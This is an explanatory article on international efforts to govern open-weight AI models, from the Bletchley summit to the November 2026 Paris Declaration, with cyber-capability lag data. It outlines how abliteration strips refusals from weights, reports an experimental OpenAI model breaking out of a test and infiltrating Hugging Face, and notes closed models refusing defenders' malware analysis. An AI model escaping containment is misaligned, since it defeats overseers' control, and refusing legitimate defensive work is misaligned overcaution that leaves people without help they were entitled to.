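# International agreements on safeguards for open-weight AI models

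## How open-weight models cross borders and what states can agree on

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Most of the leading ones come from China, the West's largest distribution site for them belongs to a US company, and people run them all over the world. International agreements on safeguards are attempts by governments to limit the harm a copy can do once the developer no longer controls it. As of early December 2026, no treaty sets rules for open-weight models. Governments have signed declarations that touch on the subject, the United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI, and researchers have proposed agreements that would go further.

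### What a developer publishes

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's outputs, and their final values determine how it responds to what a user types. The software that runs a model is mostly standard and free, so anyone who has the file effectively has the model.

With a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, the model's weights stay on servers under the developer's control, and customers send requests and receive answers. An open-weight developer uploads the weights to a site such as Hugging Face, where strangers download copies. People often loosely call these models "open source". Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves that term for models that also come with their training data and code. Few qualify. Mozilla's *The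 State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, and none comes with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Outsiders can therefore run, alter and probe an open-weight model, but they usually cannot see what it was trained on, so compliance with a rule about training data would have to be checked some other way.

### Why safeguards do not travel with the file

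Developers train a model to decline harmful requests, which puts the safeguard inside the weights. Whoever hosts the model can add safeguards outside the weights by using classifiers to screen requests and answers, monitoring accounts, and banning users who misbehave.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its trained refusals and run it without the host's safeguards. The refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so a user can remove them by adjusting the weights, though the effort required varies by model. The host's safeguards are even easier to avoid because they are separate programs that aren't included in the download. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and concluded that users who host any open-weight model themselves can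 circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are.

The developer also cannot take the model back. A company that discovers a flaw in a closed model can patch it overnight or switch the model off. Deleting an open-weight model from the site where it was first published doesn't remove the copies already downloaded, and the developer has no way to find them all. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the counterpart to CAISI, describes the resulting risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible" where a model has dangerous capabilities.

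Many governments that negotiate over open-weight models also want them, partly because a released model is permanent. AISI notes that users can keep their data private, adapt the model to a specific task and rely on a base that no provider will change or withdraw. The lack of restrictions sometimes helps defenders too. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and infiltrated Hugging Face. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but turned to a Chinese open-weight model after they refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

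### How far behind, and how widely used

The urgency of an agreement depends largely on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. In its July study, AISI measured this lag for cyber attack skills. It gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones meant for specialists with at least ten years of experience. It also tested them on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end without help. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On a range that imitates a corporate network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months earlier. These results give an estimated lag of four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months the institute had found for open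 models released between January and September 2025.

AISI notes that the upper figure rests on fewer tests. The institute also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them. The result covers only cyber skills, and it does not show that open models will repeat the unusually large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

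Other measurements give similar results. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones on cyber ability, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the top open model (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The leading open-weight model is now Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, on 3 December it matched a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best US open-weight model, Amazon's two-day-old Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka compares only models the public can use, so the gap with laboratories' private models may be larger. If the pattern holds, a government that sees a worrying new ability in a closed model has roughly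 half a year before a freely downloadable model offers the same ability without the host's protections.

Use is already international. Chinese models took 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, more than those of any other country, as Hugging Face (2026) reported in March. Download counts are a rough guide: automated systems fetch small models again and again, and about half of all downloads over the past four years went to models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear home country. A count of actual use points the same way, however. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many different models, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were open-weight and seven of those eight were Chinese-built, according to Mozilla. (The ranking is by tokens, the fragments of text that models process. It leaves out everyone who goes straight to a developer's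 own app, which probably flatters open models.)

Price explains some of this. One full run on AISI's simulated corporate network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Policy also explains some of it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes a feedback loop in which most Chinese laboratories publish their weights and charge little, wide adoption leads to improvements, and the improvements lead to more adoption. By March 2026, outside developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. A rule addressed to Alibaba would not by itself bind those developers.

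Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restrictions on American developers are unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious actors elsewhere. Stoica offers this as a reason to doubt restrictions altogether, but it is equally a reason to want developers in other countries under the same rule, rather than have one country act alone.

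### Five points where an agreement could act

An open-weight model goes through training, pre-release testing, release and hosting before someone uses or misuses it. The developer controls the first three stages, and control then passes to whoever hosts a copy and whoever uses it.

The developer controls **training**, and only a government with authority over the developer or its data centres can compel it to train differently. Training is the only stage at which a developer or government can decide that a model will never acquire a dangerous skill, or try to build in guardrails that resist removal. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States, with an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity, is best placed to invent such methods, and that it should share them with China as it once shared nuclear safety technology with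 the Soviet Union. States that make advanced chips can also influence training indirectly through export controls.

**Testing before release** depends on the developer granting access. Developers sometimes offer a model as a hosted service for a few days before they publish its weights, and outsiders can test it during that time. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American institutes published a joint evaluation. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and its safeguards did not prevent it from trying. The institutes had no power to make a Chinese company fix the model or delay its release, and Moonshot went on to publish the weights. Its next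 flagship followed the same timetable. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) gives 24 October as the launch date, and the weights came out on 4 November. Eleven days leaves little time for a serious evaluation, and even less for two governments to agree on what the results mean. A testing agreement would have to lengthen this period or have testing start before the hosted launch.

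The developer decides whether to release a model, within the limits set by its home government. A platform can then refuse to host the file, but Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, two AI governance researchers, argue in The Wire China that barriers around a platform do little to slow distribution. They note that China blocks Hugging Face, yet Chinese companies' models still dominate the platform's downloads. After release, any remaining safeguards have to work on copies of the model.

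**Hosting** matters because the largest models are too big for most people to run. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when compressed, which 问舟 judges too large for practically any single machine with consumer graphics cards. Most users will therefore reach such a model through a cloud company, which can screen requests and close accounts much as a closed developer does. Developers also keep some influence over hosting through their licences. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with it, though internal use is exempt, TechInformed reported. Moonshot's motive is presumably commercial, but the same kind of clause could carry a safety condition. These controls don't reach small models, which people can run without a host. Half of the open models that people downloaded in 2025 had 406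 million parameters or fewer, by Hugging Face's figures.

Users and the states where they live control how a model is **used**. Much of the danger arises at this stage, from the software that lets a model open files or run code. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety "increasingly depends on the whole system around a model", including the permissions that an agent receives. Criminal law already covers hacking with any tool, but police can enforce it only after the damage is done and only where they can reach the offender.

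An agreement needs more countries the later it applies on the path from training and release to hosting and use. A rule on training or release could be largely effective with only the few states whose companies build leading open-weight models, currently mainly China and the United States. A rule on hosting needs every country with large data centres for rent, and a rule on use needs almost every country in the world.

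### The forms an agreement could take

Governments can also choose how firmly to commit themselves.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States that have consented to it; companies only through national law | Legal responsibility; after a serious breach the other parties may suspend or end the treaty |
| Political declaration | Nobody in law; the governments that endorsed it are answerable politically | Criticism and loss of credibility |
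| Parallel national statements | Each government, by its own word alone | The other government may drop its own statement |
| Incident channel | The governments at either end, as far as the founding text obliges them to use it | Usually only lost trust, and perhaps a warning that comes too late |
| Company pledge | The company that made it | Bad publicity; in some countries, legal action if the pledge misled customers |

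Even the strongest of these, a treaty, has a gap for open-weight models. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so a developer in a non-party country could lawfully publish a model that every party had banned, and users in the party countries could download it. Parallel statements are quick and have worked between rivals, though they look weaker than a treaty. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents each announced deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons without negotiating a treaty, although neither side could verify much of what the other did.

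Writing in The Wire China after the Trump-Xi summit in Beijing in May 2026, Loke and Casper think that open-weight models are a promising place for the two powers to start, and that the powers "need not begin with a formal treaty". They propose a working group of technical and policy experts that could later produce shared standards for high-risk models. Their main argument is that anyone can download an open-weight model and test whether it meets a standard, so neither government has to let inspectors into its laboratories or take the other's word. That is a real advantage over closed models, but the public can run these tests only after a model is published, when it can no longer be recalled if it fails. Testing can expose a breach and perhaps deter the next one, but preventing the first would still require access before release.

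Hedlin adds that two governments can compare their commitments more easily if both have leading open-weight models to restrain, and that an American proposal that in practice covered only Chinese models would look like an attempt to hold back a competitor. When Hedlin wrote this in September, most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese. Since 1 December the United States has been able to offer limits on Amazon's Ergo, which is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

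## What summit and UN statements said about open models, 2023 to September 2026

None of the joint statements on AI that governments issued between November 2023 and September 2026 set a rule for publishing model weights. Most do not mention open models. The rest describe them mainly as worth sharing and mention the dangers briefly or not at all.

### How a summit text is made

The host of a summit drafts a statement and sends it to the governments it has invited. Their officials, known at the G7 as sherpas, negotiate the wording for weeks or months, so the text is usually nearly finished when the leaders arrive to endorse it. No parliament ratifies the statement, and normally no one is responsible for checking what governments do afterwards.

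The declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026 commits governments to so little that they can join late, and the reported number of participants kept changing. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that circulated among member states, has "(number)" where the count of countries should go. The final version, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published, has the same opening lines apart from spelling but omits the number. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU. In March, *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), in the Indian government's magazine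 New India Samachar, put the total at 91.

This way of drafting favours vague wording, because any government that dislikes a sentence can threaten to stay out and the host wants many countries to join. Precise wording is especially hard to agree on for open release. Countries without a leading laboratory want models that they can run themselves, Chinese companies publish most of the best ones, and security officials in many of the same countries worry about misuse. The drafters in New Delhi wrote "where appropriate" so that all of them could agree.

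| Text | Endorsed by | Notable absentees | On open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Russia | Nothing |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | Nothing specific |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 61 signatories, including China and India | US, UK | AI should be "open" |
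| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at first, including the US and China | None of the main AI powers | "Open-source AI applications" can help AI spread |
| G7 Vision on AI Openness, May 2026 | G7 digital ministers | China (not a G7 member) | Benefits, a caveat and a set of labels |
| G7 growth statement, Evian, June 2026 | G7 leaders; Egypt, Kenya and South Korea in support | China (not a G7 member) | Nothing |
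| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at first | US, China, and at first France and the UK | Nothing |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, governments focused on the most capable general-purpose models and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from them. They said the developers of such models had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. The declaration has no clause on open models. That omission mattered less then, because the strongest models were all closed and the open ones were well behind. Bletchley's lasting result was two institutes. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, now AISI, around the summit, and the United States announced the body that later became CAISI in the same week. The two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3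 in July 2026.

The most important text from the Seoul summit in May 2024 was a set of company pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Only ten countries and the EU backed the leaders' Seoul Declaration, and China did not. Under the commitments, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris, setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. If no measure could do so, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

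Read literally, that covers open release, since publishing the weights is one way of deploying a model. Several open-weight developers signed, including Meta, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The commitments also include considering foreseeable misuse and how well protections work, which could lead a conscientious company to consider safeguard removal. But the text does not require a company to assume that users will remove a model's refusals, or to apply a stricter threshold to a model that it cannot withdraw. The only line about weights calls for investment in security to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights", so it stops applying to a model once the developer publishes its weights.

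The French hosts of the February 2025 summit shifted the emphasis with a statement whose priorities include "ensuring AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". "Open" could refer to weights, markets or who takes part in decisions, and signatories did not have to choose between these meanings. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counts 61 signatories. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, for more or less opposite reasons. The British government said the statement was unclear on global governance and did not adequately address national security, while the American vice-president, JD Vance, used the summit to warn against too much regulation.

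New Delhi hosted the fourth summit in the series and the first in the global South (Nolan 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The Week describes the summit as a turn from frontier risks and guardrails towards development, though Paris had already gone some way in that direction. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar 2026) reprints the whole declaration, which mentions openness only in the part on economic growth. That part says that "Open-source AI applications and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate", can help AI systems to scale and to work in new settings. Applications are products built with AI, so the sentence does not clearly cover model weights.

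The part on security is no firmer. Governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of suitable policy frameworks. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a declaration of fewer than a thousand words. Signatories also "take note" of several initiatives, including a charter on spreading access to AI resources, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging them without approving them. The soft wording probably explains why the United States, which had refused to sign in Paris, signed this declaration.

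### The G7's labels and the Evian summit

The most detailed international text on open models from this period is a guide to vocabulary. The digital ministers of the G7 (2026) issued it in Paris on 29 May 2026 as a "non-binding reference", because companies were using the word "open" for very different things. The ministers ask anyone who calls an AI open to state at least which components are available and with what restrictions. They also propose four labels:

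- **Open Source AI with Open Data** comes with its weights, its code and all its training data, under an open-source licence.
- **Open Source AI** is the same, except that where the developer cannot legally or technically share some of the data, it describes that data in detail instead.
- **Open Weights AI** comes with its weights and the code needed to run it, again under an open-source licence.
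- **Weights Available AI** also comes with weights and code, but its licence restricts how people may use it.

The last two labels differ in whether the model has an open-source licence, which the ministers define as one that lets people use, inspect, modify and redistribute the model without restrictions. Kimi K3 would therefore get the lowest label, because its licence makes certain businesses sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. So would a model whose licence forbade users to remove its safeguards. This gives a developer that wants the better label a small reason to leave safety conditions out of its licence.

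The ministers discuss danger only briefly. They write that openness "should be assessed in light of issues such as dual-use concerns", meaning concerns about abilities that serve both peaceful and harmful ends, and also list security vulnerabilities and supply-chain risks. They leave the study of malicious use and accountability to future work. None of the four labels depends on what a model can do or how well its safeguards resist removal, so a harmless translation model and a capable hacking model could have the same label.

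The G7's leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June 2026. Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, listed nine statements that they adopted unanimously, none of them mainly about frontier AI. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has a paragraph on AI, but it doesn't mention open models. It asks finance ministers and central bank governors to keep discussing AI's opportunities and risks, and asks the G7's group of cyber experts to share more information. A Bank of England official had already warned, in a speech on the Bank for International Settlements' website, that open models may trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months and that their safeguards can be breached.

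The G7 leaders were preoccupied with access to closed models. On 12 June the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice (Bitter, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, 2026). Other members saw how much they depended on decisions in Washington. According to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026), the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models.

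Macron said he wanted to stop frontier models "falling into the hands of authoritarian regimes" and of people who might threaten other countries' security. Democracies would work out common standards, and ministers would meet in September to finish the plan. This approach can work for models that stay on their developers' servers, but it does not fit open-weight models, which anyone can download. Bitter notes that the framework leaves out China. The suspension may even have strengthened the case for open weights among America's allies, since no government can switch off a copy running on someone else's computers.

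### The Call for Control and the Security Council

A group of national leaders published a firmer text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September 2026, during the annual gathering at the United Nations. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, head the list of signatories. Other first signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. More leaders could still join, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission.

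The signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to do the work. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

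This goes well beyond the voluntary measures that governments had endorsed in New Delhi seven months earlier, but it is still only a call. The signatories address their demand for mandatory testing to companies, which cannot make it mandatory for their competitors, and do not promise to pass laws themselves. Neither the United States nor China, whose governments have authority over most frontier developers, signed.

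The Call has no clause on open models, but two of its demands would affect them. The first is pre-deployment testing, which for an open-weight model would have to happen before the developer publishes the weights. The second is the proposed institution, which could be more useful for open models than its sponsors suggest. Open models trail closed ones, so if states met when a closed model crossed a threshold, they would have some months to decide what to do about the open ones.

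On 23 September the Security Council held a briefing on the subject, initiated by France, which held the presidency that month. The meeting produced only speeches. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyber attacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. That argument is especially strong for models that anyone can download.

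Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued for openness, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Delangue called the main danger the "asymmetry of powerful AI", meaning that attackers could have stronger systems than defenders, or that a handful of companies or countries could have systems that nobody else does. Delangue said wider use of open-source tools would spread both capability and control, and suggested making companies share full records of what their AI agents do, so that others can learn from attacks like the one on Hugging Face in July.

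Hugging Face's business is distributing open models, so its chief executive has a commercial interest in the issue. The company's experience supports half of the argument, since it ended up using an open model to investigate the July attack. The other half is weaker because open release helps attackers as well as defenders. The measures Xinhua reports from the speech concern transparency about incidents rather than safeguards on released models.

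The other three briefers asked for more international systems and agreements. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both wanted a shared system for reporting incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban would cover open models without mentioning them, because it would apply to what people do with any model, however it was released. It would depend on every state policing its own users.

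The permanent members disagreed widely about how to govern AI. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, argued that preventing a disaster could not be left to the companies and promised to seek a single set of global standards when the UK chairs the G20 in 2027 (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure". Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called for international cooperation that gives development and security equal weight, and Russia's deputy representative wanted each state to decide its own controls (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes the United States and China as split over whether AI needs global guardrails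 or should be left largely to the market.

These disagreements matter because the Security Council, unlike a summit, can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, including states that would never have signed a treaty. In 2004 it used that power to require all states to pass laws against terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction. A similar resolution on open-weight models would cover the states that any treaty leaves out, but each of the five permanent members could veto it, and the evidence from September suggests that at least the United States would.

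### Openness as a public good

Outside the safety summits, governments had already been more positive about open models. In the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024, they list "open artificial intelligence models" among digital public goods, alongside open-source software and open data. The models must comply with privacy and other applicable law and "do no harm". The "do no harm" condition could in principle be the basis for a rule on safeguards, but the Compact does not define it, and nobody has the task of deciding whether a particular model meets it.

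China has taken up this idea most actively. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang presented in Shanghai in July 2025, encourages cross-border open-source communities and platforms so that countries can share basic resources and avoid duplicate investment. The plan also calls for an open-source compliance system and technical safety guidelines, but it does not specify what a developer must do before releasing a model. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. The Chinese government presented it chiefly as a way to share technology and help developing countries build their own capacity, rather than as a body to inspect models.

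The leaders of the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, took a similar position in a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro the same month. They wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance and fairer access to AI for developing countries, and they supported open-source cooperation.

These positions serve China's commercial interests, but the American government also favours open release. Its AI Action Plan, published three days before China's, encourages open-source and open-weight models partly because they could become global standards and so have strategic value. The two powers are competing to supply the open models that other countries use. Both would therefore resist a proposal to restrict release, even if each would welcome restrictions on the other's models.

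The countries that favor openness and those that favor safety measures overlap. South Africa and the United Arab Emirates belong to BRICS and also signed the Call for Control. A government can, without contradiction, want free access to capable models and want them tested first. That may be the most sensible position for a country with no frontier laboratory of its own.

### Whether voluntary pledges change conduct

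The Seoul commitments are the easiest of these texts to check because they required companies to publish safety policies by February 2025. In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. Twenty companies had signed the commitments by then. The signatories missing from METR's list included Mistral, Zhipu and MiniMax, which all publish model weights, so the pledge was least effective among the companies most relevant to open-weight safeguards.

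The pledge could have prompted at most nine of the twelve frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit began. The deadline seems to have prompted some of the nine, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published in the days before the Paris summit or as it opened. Meta's framework is the most relevant, because Meta was then the leading American publisher of open weights. Meta wrote that it would not release a model that the company itself judged high-risk until it had reduced the risk, and would stop developing one that it judged critical.

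DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments, but in December 2024 they joined fifteen other Chinese companies in a domestic safety pledge. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, found the pledge broadly similar to the Western commitments. Western governments have no authority to enforce it, but it suggests that leading Chinese developers would find the idea of such commitments familiar.

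In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani examined sixteen companies that had made eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. They wrote a scoring rubric for each commitment and graded the companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On the commitment to protect model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

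The researchers could grade only public evidence, and a company has good reason not to publish the details of how it guards its most valuable files. A zero therefore means that outsiders had no evidence of good security, whether or not the company had it. For an agreement between states, this is almost as bad as poor security, because a government cannot rely on a foreign company's promise if it cannot check whether the company keeps it. The commitment also covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, a phrase that reappeared in Seoul a year later, so the study's scores are little evidence of how companies behave once they choose to publish their weights. No Chinese company was in the sample.

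Supporters of declarations argue that they prepare the ground for law, and their best example is the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul in May 2024. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice under the EU's AI Act that calls for a similar document from developers of the most capable models, and in September California made one compulsory for large frontier developers. Legislators found it easier to require something that a dozen companies had already written. Diplomats also build on earlier texts. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of November 2026 (Dutch government, 2026) lists the Seoul commitments, the Evian meeting, the Security Council session and the Call for Control as its groundwork.

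Critics answer that declarations can be used as a substitute for law. A government that has endorsed a declaration can tell voters that it has acted, and a company that has signed a pledge can argue that regulation is unnecessary. The summits give this view some support, because governments went from warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley to recognising industry-led voluntary measures in New Delhi while the models became far more capable.

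The record on safety frameworks favours the supporters, although the binding rules came from the EU and California, not from any international body. Little evidence supports their argument for open-weight models. Legislators could turn the frameworks into law because the Seoul commitments described them fairly precisely, but no summit text before November 2026 described any duty for developers who publish weights.

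## The Paris Declaration of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and AI companies signed a declaration in which developers acknowledge that people can remove a model's safeguards. Earlier summit texts had not mentioned this problem. But the developers did not promise any specific action on it, and the signatories do not include the United States, China or any of the leading Chinese open-weight developers.

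### One text with several names

President Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. About fifty political leaders, company heads and researchers took part, some in Paris and some by video.

The Dutch government published the text as the "Paris Declaration on AI safety and security". Most press reports call the same text the "Paris Call", the title that Macron's office used in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Canada posted it under a third title, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Canadian text differs only in omitting "verification" from the areas that urgently need results, probably because it comes from an earlier draft. The omission has little practical effect, since the declaration never explains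 who would verify anything or how.

The Paris Declaration is easily confused with two other French texts. France launched a "Paris Call" on security in cyberspace in 2018, and the day after the November meeting dozens of countries signed a separate French declaration on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026).

### Who signed and who did not

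The Dutch list has nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also has nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

Other lists differ because the declaration stayed open to new endorsements. Canada's list has only six governments and omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had joined the discussion that day, so the British signature probably came slightly later. Canada also lists a tenth company, Japan's Sakana AI. It is unclear whether Sakana withdrew or was left off the Dutch list by omission. Four civil society groups are also on the Canadian list, including LawZero, the research organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded.

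At least six of the nine companies have published model weights. Mistral and Cohere have published weights for language models, and Black Forest Labs for image generators. Microsoft and OpenAI keep their strongest models closed but have released smaller ones. Hugging Face publishes some models of its own but matters far more as the site where people download other developers' models. Anthropic keeps its Claude models closed.

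Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make the most capable open-weight models, did not sign the declaration. Neither did Amazon, which has since released the strongest American open-weight model. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that Google and Meta are also absent. The United States and China did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion.

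France stayed out of the Call for Control in September, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported at the time, but signed the Paris Declaration in November. Germany signed the Call for Control but not the declaration. Governments that want some international rule for frontier AI have therefore split their support between two overlapping texts, and no government with authority over a leading open-weight developer has signed either.

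### What the signatories commit to and what they only recognise

The declaration creates no legal obligations, but its choice of verbs still matters. If a company commits to disclosing a model's known risks and then hides one, critics can accuse it of breaking a promise. They cannot do so if the company has only acknowledged a risk, because that does not promise any action.

| Subject | Who | Strength of the wording |
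|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Policy makers, researchers and developers | Commit |
| Publication of evaluation findings that are not sensitive | All signatories | Agree |
| Compliance with national safety standards | All signatories | Commit |
| Legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Policy makers | Recognise a need |
| Disclosure of capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | Commit |
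| Support for independent evaluators | Developers | Commit, "where appropriate" |
| Ways to shut a model down | Developers | Commit, for operations "within their control" |
| Safeguard removal and open weights | Developers | Acknowledge |
| Continuous risk management and internal testing | Developers | Recognise the importance |
| Incident reports and early warning | All signatories | Commit in general, but only "recognize the value" of particular steps |
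| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Policy makers | Commit |

Nothing in the table has a deadline, whereas the Seoul commitments of 2024 gave companies a date by which to publish their safety frameworks.

### The clause on open-weight models

In the clause on open weights, developers "acknowledge the risk posed by the removal or circumvention of safeguards, including abliteration". They also acknowledge that the risk needs attention, and that any response should keep open-weight models useful to researchers, innovators and people who work on safety.

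Abliteration is a way of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. In many models, refusal depends largely on a single pattern of internal activity. Someone with the weights can find this pattern by comparing how the model processes harmful and harmless requests, then alter the weights so that the pattern no longer forms. The model keeps most of its other abilities and needs no retraining. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that removing guardrails once took time and deep expertise but has become much easier and more popular in recent months. "Circumvention" is a broader term that also covers jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Jailbreaks work on closed models too.

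The clause on safeguard removal lacks the specifics that a rule would need. It sets no capability threshold for the models it covers, no test of resistance to removal, no deadline for developers and no duty to withhold the weights of a model that fails. A signatory could publish a very capable model whose refusals anyone can remove in an afternoon and still comply with the declaration, as long as it disclosed the risks it knew about.

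The clause also leaves out most of the people who remove safeguards. It is in a list of commitments by "developers of frontier models", but the people who remove safeguards are usually outsiders who downloaded the model. Although the governments signed the whole declaration, in it they do not promise to regulate safeguard removal or even acknowledge the risk themselves.

Even if the United States had signed in Paris, nothing in the declaration would oblige it to act against a company like Abliteration, an American firm that Gizmodo reports is building a model meant never to refuse a request. No federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards, and open-source models are exempt from the voluntary government check that other new models may go through before release. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called the company's latest release a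 wake-up call for American policymakers.

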